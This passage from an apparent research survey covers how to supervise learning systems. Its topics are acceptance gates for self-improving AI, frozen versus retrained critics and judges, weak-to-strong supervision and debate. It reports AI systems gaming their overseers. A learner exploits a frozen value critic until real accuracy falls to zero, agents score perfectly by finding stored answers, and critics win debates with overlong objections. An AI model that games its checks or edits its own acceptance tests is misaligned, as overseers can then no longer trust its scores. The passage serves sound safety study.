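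GRAFT can fail if the learner starts cheating on every problem, because there are then no honest successes to reinforce. This happened in a variant of one simple task, where a penalty worked slightly better. The method can also lose useful skills, because unflagged answers update FORGET too, and removing FORGET deletes what it learned from them. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, and they used simple rules as monitors for reinforcement learning. They did not test a language model as the monitor, so it is unclear how well GRAFT would work with a monitor whose errors are less regular.

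### Keeping or rolling back a finished update

A gate on whole updates compares a new version with an earlier one and either keeps it or rolls the system back. Its accuracy depends on how many candidates are real improvements in the first place. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate updates are improvements. The gate passes 70 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the other 900, so it accepts 70 improvements and 90 other updates. Only 70 / 160, or 44 per cent, of the accepted updates are improvements. In general the share is

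π · s / (π · s + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of candidates that are improvements, s is the share of improvements that pass, and f is the share of the rest that pass. If the gate passed every improvement, the result would rise only to 53 per cent. Reducing f from 10 to 1 per cent would raise it to 89 per cent.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured a similar problem in agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. When the gate accepted any candidate with a higher validation score, 45.59 per cent of the accepted updates were actually worse. Chance differences on a small test can make a worse version look better, and reusing the same test makes this more likely. Most studies of this kind of gate examine changes to the text and software around a model rather than to its weights, but the decision to accept a new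 checkpoint works the same way.

The TRUST gate collects evidence one test task at a time. The evidence starts at 1, grows when the candidate does better than the current version, and shrinks when it does worse. If the candidate is unacceptably worse, the expected evidence never exceeds 1, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the evidence must reach 20 for the candidate to pass. The guarantee depends on the correction for reusing test tasks being large enough.

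TRUST limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse. A gate designed to avoid even one false acceptance in a whole run has to become very strict. Each mistake raises the false evolution rate by less as acceptances accumulate, so the same amount of the error budget allows a larger α. After three acceptances, α can be four times as large and the required evidence a quarter as high. TRUST reduced the share of inferior updates to 2.78 per cent and achieved larger final gains than the other statistical gates tested.

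A strict gate can still do more harm than good. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic pushing task in which one cautious gate accepted no updates and another accepted 31.6 per cent. In separate runs, accepting every update led to better learning than either gate. But in Robo-COP, another simulated system, success reached 73.8 per cent when the system adopted a newly fine-tuned policy only after verifying an improvement, and 65.8 per cent when it fine-tuned on a fixed schedule. A gate is less useful when most candidates are improvements or when mistakes are easy to reverse. Mistakes are often hard to reverse on a real robot, because restoring the earlier software does not repair a damaged gripper.

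A gate that compares each update only with the current version can let small losses add up. If it allows each update to lose up to 2 points on one category of tasks, ten updates can lose 20 points in total, even as the average score rises. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) instead compares each category with a fixed starting score. This limits the total loss to the tolerance plus twice the largest estimation error, however many updates the gate accepts. In the paper's prompt-editing experiments, 13 of 30 runs without such an anchor lost a category at some point while the average rose. None of the 30 runs lost one when the gate used either the starting score or the best score so far as the anchor, but the gate accepted fewer updates.

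### Acceptance rules that the system cannot edit

If a system can change its own acceptance rules, it can pass the gate without improving. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore requires developers to write the acceptance tests before they build the feature to be tested. The part of the system that proposes changes cannot edit these tests. For self-improvement, the gate follows five rules:

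- an update must bring a strict, verified gain and pass adversarial tests;
- the system cannot change the acceptance criteria;
- one step must be enough to reverse any accepted update;
- the evaluation cannot rely only on old tests;
- the gain must come from externally verified answers, not from the model's stated confidence.

Soni's software checked these rules on all 72 possible inputs in a simplified model of the gate. It also checked five deliberately broken gates, one for each rule, and found the fault in every case. These detections make the check stronger evidence because they show that the software can reject a faulty gate.

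In a test on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20 to 70 per cent after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only raised the model's confidence and another that lowered its accuracy. Soni designed and graded the test, which was run only once. The exhaustive check shows that the simplified gate follows its rules, but it cannot show that the accuracy tests measure what the developers care about.

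### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that rewrites prompts for legal review and code assessment. Each change goes through three checks, in this order:

| Check | What it examines | Approximate cost | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical rules | Number of edits, forbidden instructions, valid format | Negligible | A rejection is final |
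| Model review | Whether the change looks general and sound | 10,000 tokens | A mechanical rejection overrides its approval |
| Full evaluation | Results on the test suite | 10 million tokens | Decides whether the change stays |

The system applies a change only if it passes both the mechanical rules and the model review. It then runs the full evaluation, the only step that measures the change's effect, and keeps the change only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. Running the cheaper checks first saves money because rejected changes never reach the full evaluation. The mechanical rules reliably catch the faults they cover, but they can't show whether a change helps. The model reviewer can assess what a change means, but its only input is the text, and persuasive wording can sway its verdict.

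Over about 50 rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these changes lowered the pass rate after the model reviewer had approved them, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. If the reviewer had made the final decision, the system would have kept all six.

The full evaluation can fail too. In an early prototype, a change replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's output, so it gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. The average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. In another case, agents scored 100 per cent on a test by finding stored answers, compared with 68.1 per cent without access to them. Wahi now adds a test case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating.

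The final rule also accepts ties and gains of any size. Most test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and repeating an unchanged test could shift the result by one case, which is more than 5 percentage points in a suite that small. Some accepted changes may therefore have been no better than what they replaced, as with the simple gate that Gao and colleagues tested.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

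Better tests and stricter thresholds can reduce a gate's errors, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, without further restrictions, these measures cannot eliminate both kinds of error. They treat each version of a system as a program p and define its true score J(p) as 1 if the program, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and as 0 otherwise. A candidate q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p).

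The theorem states that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else, under these assumptions:

- the gate is a computer program that always stops with a verdict;
- the guarantee must hold for every pair of current version and candidate;
- a candidate can be any program, including one that runs the gate on itself;
- the true score depends on what the candidate eventually does, with no time limit.

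The proof constructs a candidate program for which either decision by the gate is wrong. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

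A similar argument shows that no program can find even one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one. Random decisions with a bounded error rate do not help either, because a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the more likely verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

The theorem does not rule out some more restricted gates. A gate that runs a limited number of candidates for at most T steps each can find an improvement whenever one is measurable within T steps. The self-referring candidate is no longer a counterexample, because it needs more than T steps to run the gate. A gate can also give up one of the two guarantees. For example, it can accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement, but it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem covers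 only computer programs, so it does not apply to a person making the decision, though people make mistakes too.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that ordinary gates fail often. Training runs already have time limits and a finite number of candidates. The more practical concern is that a guarantee about the score within the time limit does not extend to the true score.

Moser and colleagues give an example of updates that raise a system's bounded score while lowering its true score. Suppose a system solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. After five updates, the system solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its bounded score has risen from 0 to 5 and its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that measured the bounded score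 perfectly would have accepted every update.

No program in this example refers to itself or is meant to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the lost slow solutions. The developers would also need to have kept the starting version, because rolling back the last update would recover only one of the five lost tasks.

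## Freezing the supervisor compared with retraining it

The system being trained shouldn't be able to edit its own acceptance tests. It is less obvious whether a critic or judge should also stay fixed for a whole training run.

### The case for freezing

A frozen supervisor gives the learner a stable target. If the same answer scores 0.6 one week and 0.8 the next, developers cannot tell whether a rising average comes from a better learner or from a change in the supervisor's scoring.

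Freezing the supervisor also saves memory, but relatively little time. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li and colleagues trained both the critic and the learner, and their runs took 11 to 25 per cent longer than plain GRPO. Most of the extra time went on the learner's revised attempts, which a frozen critic would also require.

Developers can audit a frozen supervisor once, before the run. If the supervisor trains at every step, they have a new model to check each time. Two models that train on the same reward may also develop shared habits that raise the reward without improving their output.

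However, a frozen judge can become less accurate as the learner's answers change. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2 per cent of plain answers and 30 per cent of answers formatted as outlines. If a tenth of the learner's answers are outlines, the judge's overall error rate is 4.8 per cent. If training raises that share to 80 per cent, the error rate rises to 24.4 per cent, an increase that an audit of early answers would have missed.

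### Staleness and exploitation

A fixed supervisor can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is staleness, when its feedback no longer fits the learner's current errors. In the coat problem, the learner might now calculate the price after the increase correctly but report the size of the cut, $25, as the final price. A stale critic still tells it to apply the second percentage to the increased price of $100, which is correct but which the learner already does.

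Exploitation, as in the rubric experiments, means that the learner has found inputs the supervisor misjudges.

When a critic goes stale, its feedback helps less and less and progress slows, whereas when a learner exploits a judge, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Exploitation also requires the supervisor's output to influence the reward or the gradient, so a learner gains nothing by fooling a critic that only writes comments while a program marks the answers.

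A stale critic needs further training on the learner's current mistakes, while an exploited judge needs correct labels for the answers it misjudges, which have to come from a more reliable source.

### ECHO and its frozen critic

Li and colleagues designed ECHO to prevent staleness. It trains agents in four simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and a question-answering task with a search tool (DeepSearch). The critic starts from the same model as the learner. The learner makes one attempt at a task, and the environment scores it. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. For each critique, the learner makes a new attempt with that critique in its prompt. GRPO then updates both models.

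The learner's reward is the score of the new attempt, s_r. The critic's reward also depends on the score of the first attempt, s_o:

gain = ln( (1 − s_o + η) / (1 − s_r + η) )

with η = 0.1. Suppose the agent buys the right kind of shirt in the wrong colour and scores 0.6, then scores 0.9 after reading a critique. The gain is ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.92. An equally large improvement from 0.1 to 0.4 earns only ln(1.0 / 0.7) ≈ 0.36, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 costs 0.92. The formula is meant to make the critic look for small faults in nearly perfect attempts.

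GRPO cancels part of this effect. All eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so s_o adds the same amount to every gain and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The formula still changes the spacing between the new scores. For example, the step from 0.9 to 1.0 is a third as large as the step from 0.6 to 0.9 on the plain scale, but three quarters as large on the gain scale. If an environment gives only scores of 0 or 1, the formula makes no difference.

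To test the value of training the critic, the researchers froze it and left everything else unchanged:

| Learner and critic | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
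| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained critic | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

The trained critic did best in all eight comparisons. The frozen one beat plain GRPO in five of them, but on SciWorld both learners scored about 10 points lower with it than with no critic.

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to staleness. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose the learner's failures at early, middle and late stages of training, and the common types of failure changed. The trained critic's comments changed too. On WebShop, the share of comments giving only general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent, while the share identifying a precise error rose from 13 to 42 per cent.

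These results do not isolate the effect of staleness, because the frozen critic had never trained in these environments. Without training, Qwen3-4B scores 4.5 on SciWorld, so it was probably a poor critic of SciWorld attempts from the start. Freezing also did the most damage on SciWorld, even though the types of failure overlapped more between stages there than on WebShop or DeepSearch. This suggests that the critic's initial weakness mattered more than staleness on SciWorld. The WebShop result looks more like staleness, since the run with the frozen critic did well early on and then slowed.

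Training the critic is not always enough either. When the researchers replaced the gain formula with the plain difference in scores, Qwen3-4B reached 78.55 on SciWorld, slightly below GRPO.

### A critic trained first and then frozen

A cleaner test would compare a critic that stops training with one that continues. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, using creative writing and research reports. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. It scores the critique from 1 to 10 on whether it identifies a real weakness, the learner acts on it and that aspect of the answer improves. This score is the critic's reward. The learner then trains on pairs of answers to make the successful revision more probable and the first answer less probable.

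| Critic used to train Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, frozen and not trained as a critic | 75.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained and then frozen | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, updated in three rounds | 76.72 |

The two versions with a trained critic used the same numbers of tasks and training pairs. Continuing to update the critic added 0.76 points, much less than the differences in ECHO. Human annotators saw a clearer difference, preferring the learner with the updated critic 36 times and the other learner 5 times on 50 prompts. Part of the benefit may have come from the learner's more recent answers, which the three-round version also used to build its training pairs.

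Kim and colleagues also measured how much a poor fit between critic and learner reduces the learner's gains. They trained critics for two smaller models and used them to teach Qwen3-8B. The critic fitted to Llama-3.2-3B raised the score by 2.29 points and the one fitted to Qwen3-4B by 2.75, compared with 3.63 for the critic fitted to Qwen3-8B itself. If a critic fitted to a weaker model resembles one left over from earlier in training, a frozen critic becomes less useful gradually as the learner changes.

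An irrelevant critique can be worse than none. Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.97 points when it revised its answers without a critique, by 0.55 with a critique written for a different answer, and by 2.78 with the correct critique. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that a frozen critic can leave an agent worse off than plain GRPO because the agent follows irrelevant advice.

### When the critic is still present at test time

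The largest advantage reported in mathematics for a trained critic depends on keeping the critic after training. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bi-NAC, which trains a learner and a critic together. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.6 per cent with plain reinforcement learning, 39.6 per cent with fixed feedback and 46.6 per cent with Bi-NAC.

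The last two figures are for second answers, written after feedback. Subtracting the reported improvement between the two answers gives the accuracy of the first:

| Training | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 36.6% | – |
| Fixed feedback | 32.2% | 39.6% |
| Trained critic, simpler objective | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bi-NAC | 35.2% | 46.6% |

Without its critic, the Bi-NAC learner does slightly worse than one that never had a critic. The result shows that the pair works well together, but not that the learner has absorbed the critic's help. The critic need not be a second model, since a single model trained to play both roles scored 46.8 per cent.

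The detailed comparison describes the "fixed feedback" as a generic instruction saying that the solution might contain an error, although one figure describes it as critiques from a frozen language model. It was therefore not a frozen critic in the usual sense. Comments from an actual untrained critic raised an untrained learner's accuracy by 9.6 points to 35.4 per cent, nearly as high as reinforcement learning without feedback.

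Bi-NAC rewards both models when the second answer is correct. Its critic's update has an additional term:

(1 + λ) · (success with the current learner) − λ · (success with a reference learner)

The reference stands for a learner that has fully adapted to the critic, and the software approximates it with a recent checkpoint. If λ is 1, a success by the current learner counts +2 and makes the preceding comment more probable, while a success by the reference counts −1 and makes it less probable. The update therefore favours comments that help the current learner more than they help the checkpoint. Without the reference term, accuracy was 41.8 per cent, so most of the 7-point advantage over fixed feedback comes from this objective.

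A critic rewarded this way also has an incentive to do the learner's work. Bi-NAC prompts the critic to give guidance without a solution. Yet for the problem 2^8 = 4^x, one published comment includes both the step of rewriting 4 as 2^2 and the resulting equation, 8 = 2x, which leaves the learner only a division by two.

### Exploitation of a frozen value critic

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes a clear case of exploitation. A flow language model starts with random numbers for every position in the answer, refines them together over many steps, and converts them to words at the end, instead of writing one word after another. A program then checks the answer. One of the tasks, Game24, is to reach 24 by combining four given numbers.

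The conversion to words blocks the gradient, so the program's verdict cannot directly show how to adjust the earlier numbers. The researchers therefore train a value critic (the classical kind, which writes no comments) to predict whether a half-finished answer will succeed. The learner's update follows the gradient through this critic:

(change in the critic's value per change in the unfinished answer) × (change in the unfinished answer per change in the weights)

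A learner can exploit a critic much more easily through the critic's gradient than it can exploit a written critique or a judge's score. Under GRPO, a learner must happen to write an answer that the judge overrates before training can reinforce it. The critic's gradient directly gives a direction that raises the critic's value, whether or not the answer improves. This direction is also very consistent. When Han and colleagues split 1,024 rollouts into two halves and computed the average gradient from each, the two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. For ordinary reward-based gradients, the similarity was about 0.

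The learner had 105 million parameters and started at 44.0 per cent on Game24. The researchers then compared three ways of treating the value critic:

| Value critic during training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Only its last layers retrained | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Fully retrained | 49.7% | 49.3% |

With the frozen critic, accuracy improved at first. Then, between updates 250 and 1,500, the critic's value on the training problems rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate on them fell from 78 per cent to zero. These values are log-odds, so the predicted odds of success rose from about 20:1 to more than 10^34:1.

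The critic was accurate before this training began. Its predictions correlated at 0.93 with the true outcomes, and the answer it ranked first among several to the same problem was correct 94 per cent of the time. Its gradient was also useful near the starting point. One large step along it raised accuracy by about 4 points, but a step as long as the whole distance covered in training did not improve it. Pre-training the frozen critic on more data did not prevent the collapse.

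Two other choices probably made the collapse worse. The learner maximised the log-odds, which can keep rising long after the predicted probability is practically 1, and the update had no penalty for moving away from the original model. The study did not vary either choice with a frozen critic, so this collapse is a poor guide to how quickly a written critic would fail.

### Faults in the score that trains the critic

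Retraining worked on Game24 because a program supplied correct labels for every new batch of answers. A critic rewarded by a faulty score lacks this protection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses the same external score to train both the critic and the learner, so if the score is biased or incomplete, the critic may learn to exploit it and the learner may acquire the same fault.

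Suppose a judge wrongly adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that praises itself, and the first attempt scores 0.4. A critique that improves the content raises the score to 0.6, a gain of ln(0.7 / 0.5) ≈ 0.34. A critique that recommends self-praise raises it to 0.9, a gain of ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 1.25. Training would favour the second critique, so the critic would recommend self-praise more often and the learner would pick it up. A frozen critic might recommend self-praise by chance, but it would not learn to do so more often.

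The critic in ECHO cannot correct for a bad score either, because it is prompted to treat the official result as absolutely correct. This matters little in a simulated shop, where fixed rules determine the score, but more in creative writing, where a model judges the work. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of the revisions that followed a critique, and its scores agreed with gpt-oss-120B's on the best critique for 89.5 per cent of prompts. This agreement makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one judge, but both judges could still be wrong in the same way.

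Retraining can cure staleness even if the score is imperfect, as long as higher scores still usually mean better answers. It cures exploitation only if the new labels are more reliable than the supervisor they correct. All four methods keep their final source of reward fixed, whether it is an environment, an answer check or a judge.

### Periodic and partial retraining

Developers can also update a supervisor only occasionally or only in part. Kim and colleagues update the critic three times and hold it fixed while the learner trains. This leaves three critics to audit, and developers could require each one to pass a test before they use it.

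The supervisor has to be retrained often enough that the learner doesn't have time to find its errors. On Game24 the learner took a few hundred updates to find them, so retraining the critic every thousand updates would have been too late. Critics that write feedback can probably be retrained less often when something else supplies the reward, because they become less useful more slowly as they go out of date.

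Han and colleagues retrain only part of their critic and check it regularly. The critic has a large body, which extracts features from the unfinished answer, and a small head, which turns those features into a prediction. The body stays frozen during reinforcement learning, which saves computation and keeps the target from shifting too much. After each learner update, the head gets two updates on stored answers that the program has already marked. Every ten rounds, the software uses the 256 newest answers to measure how often the critic ranks a successful answer above a failed one. If the rate is below 90 per cent, the head gets eight extra updates before the learner continues.

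The stored answers come from the last 512 rounds, a third to a half of the run, so many are out of date. The head still kept up with the learner well enough to prevent a collapse. The regular check is limited because it tests the critic at only one stage of the refinement process, while the learner follows the critic's gradient at many.

Kim and colleagues describe two other methods. Like CARE, DR-Tulu updates its scoring criteria along with the learner. In RLAC, a critic proposes likely faults in an answer and an external check verifies them, so the critic can adapt to the learner's new errors without making the final decision on whether an answer is wrong.

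## Whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger learner

Retraining a supervisor keeps it up to date, but does not necessarily make it as capable as its learner. Scalable oversight has to work even when the learner has become more capable than its supervisor. Researchers usually study this case by having a small model supervise a larger one on tasks with known answers, so they can tell when the supervisor is wrong.

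### Critics as assistants to human judges

Developers first trained language-model critics to help people judge answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to summarise a text on a given topic and to criticise such summaries. Human labellers found about 50 per cent more faults in summaries when they had eight critiques from the best model than when they worked alone.

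Some of these extra faults might have been false alarms that the labellers accepted. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers found the flaw 45 per cent of the time with the critiques and 27 per cent without. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of the labellers' objections valid in both conditions (71 and 73 per cent). The critiques also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and a reward model learns from such ratings.

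McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded plausible. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

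On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24 per cent of the cases where it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. Selection may explain part of this difference, because the first figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

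### When no person reads the critique

CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer imaginary bugs, because they could delete a false comment before it affected the result. If critiques go straight into training, nobody deletes the false comments, so the learner may make a correct answer wrong, or a judge may give that answer a low reward.

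McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. A long list with some false alarms can still help a person who checks each item, but an automatic system needs a more cautious critic or a reliable filter.

McAleese and colleagues did not train a learner on ratings made with CriticGPT's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better learner. They noted that the assumption could fail if the critic introduced consistent biases into the ratings.

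### Why criticising can be easier than solving

A solver has to get the whole solution right, while a critic needs to find only one fault. Saunders and colleagues used a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as one of their test tasks. The solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. With nine variables, there are 2^9 = 512 possible settings. A critic can show that a proposed solution is wrong by naming one false clause, which contains just three variables. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this difference "verification asymmetry".

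One of the argument's several weaknesses is that confirming an answer is right can take much more work than finding one fault, because the critic has to rule out every possible fault. A mathematical proof, for example, can fail at any step. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) finds that language models' grades for such proofs are unstable, and proposes a grader that chooses among several candidate grades, each backed by an analysis of the errors.

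Sometimes criticising an answer requires solving the problem. A critic can't say that the answer to a reading question should be A without answering the question. Saunders and colleagues also give the example of how to solve climate change. Evaluating a proposal may raise complex economic questions, whose answers may depend on predictions about the climate.

Verification asymmetry is also a comparison between a model's ability to check and its own ability to solve, whereas a weak supervisor has to find a stronger model's errors, which may be harder to spot. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Larger models were also better critics, and this ability grew faster than the difficulty, but a small frozen critic does not gain from that. *Variation in Verification* cites several studies in which models that were better at solving problems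 were also better at checking solutions.

A critic may also detect faults that it fails to describe in its written critiques. Saunders and colleagues chose the better of two summaries using either the critic's estimate of the probability that each was flawed or the severity of its written critiques, as judged by people. The probability estimates led to better choices, and their advantage did not shrink as models grew.

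### Training on a weak model's critiques

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the supervisor is a critic that only has to suggest a useful direction for revision, such as checking a boundary case. It does not have to solve the problem or give a verdict.

The researchers first tested this without training. On 60 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40 per cent and Qwen3-8B scored 71.7 per cent. When the larger model revised its answers using the smaller one's critiques, it scored 75 per cent, a gain of two problems.

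They then tested how much the quality of the critiques matters, with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 as the strong model and Phi-4-mini as the critic. For the "worst critique" condition, they chose a critique that had earlier turned a correct answer into a wrong one, if there was one. The scores give the share of tasks on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeded:

| Strong model's attempts | IFEval (following instructions) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
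|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Revised with the weak model's critiques | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Revised with the worst critique | 88.0% | 83.3% |

On IFEval, even the worst critique preserved most of the gain, so the chance to revise probably produced much of the benefit there, but on GPQA the worst critique removed the whole gain. The test did not include revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of revising from the effect of the critique more cleanly.

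The training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), repeats these steps:

1. The learner writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The learner revises each answer with the critique in its prompt.
4. The software keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. A frozen copy of the learner reads the critique and computes next-word probabilities along the original answer. The learner trains to match these probabilities without seeing the critique.

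Step 5 resembles the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, but here the feedback comes from a weaker model. The learner does not train on the revised answer, which serves only to test the critique. A critique can also pass if the learner's first and revised answers are both right.

| | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Critic | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
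| Accuracy before training | 61.6% | 38.2% |
| Best checkpoint | 68.7% | 42.7% |
| Last checkpoint | 68.7% | 39.3% |

The improvement on IFEval lasted, but most of the improvement on GPQA had disappeared by the last of ten epochs. The best checkpoint's GPQA score of 42.7 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the test had only 121 questions and the checkpoint was selected for scoring highest on them.

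Step 4 also limits what the result can show about weak supervision. The filter requires a way to check whether the revised answer is correct, so the weak model is not the only source of supervision. The results compare the learner only with its own starting point. A run that applied the same filter to revisions made without a critique would show how much the weak model contributed.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

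When there is no answer key, a judge has to decide whether an answer deserves a reward. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic improves a weak judge's decisions. They compared three procedures:

- answer only, where the judge sees the problem and a stronger model's answer;
- consultancy, where the stronger model also argues for its answer;
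- debate, where a critic, which is a second copy of the stronger model, also says whether it agrees and why.

The tasks were programming problems and abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Answers to both can be checked automatically, so the researchers could tell which of the judge's labels were right.

Macro-F1, the measure used for the labels, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 70 per cent of the answers are correct and the judge approves every answer, its accuracy is 70 per cent but its macro-F1 is 0.41, the average of its F1 scores for correct answers (0.82) and incorrect answers (0). Each F1 score combines precision, the share of answers given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of answers deserving the label that receive it.

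The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed sample of correct verdicts:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
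| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer reinforces it, while rejecting a right one mainly withholds a reward.

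In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone does not explain why debate helped in only three. In those three, the critic was also clearly better at classifying answers than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge more often just summarised the critic's comments. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

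In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a learner on the judge's labels, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. The learner, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, started slightly below the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on mathematics but soon overtook it. The learner played both generator and critic, and the judge stayed frozen. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

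Without the critic, the learner's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell after an early peak. With it, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when an answer key supplied the reward. The usual way to summarise such results is the performance gap recovered:

(method's score − baseline score) / (ceiling score − baseline score)

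In this case it is (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45 per cent. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on training the critic, so slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

Debate also gave the learner a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful argument. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the learner's accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. One key difference is that the learner in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened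 it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

### An expert who corrects the reward model

Sometimes people can judge a model's answers well but cannot read enough of them. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this problem in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert, assessing each story in detail and then scoring it. A second copy of Qwen3-8B served as the reward model.

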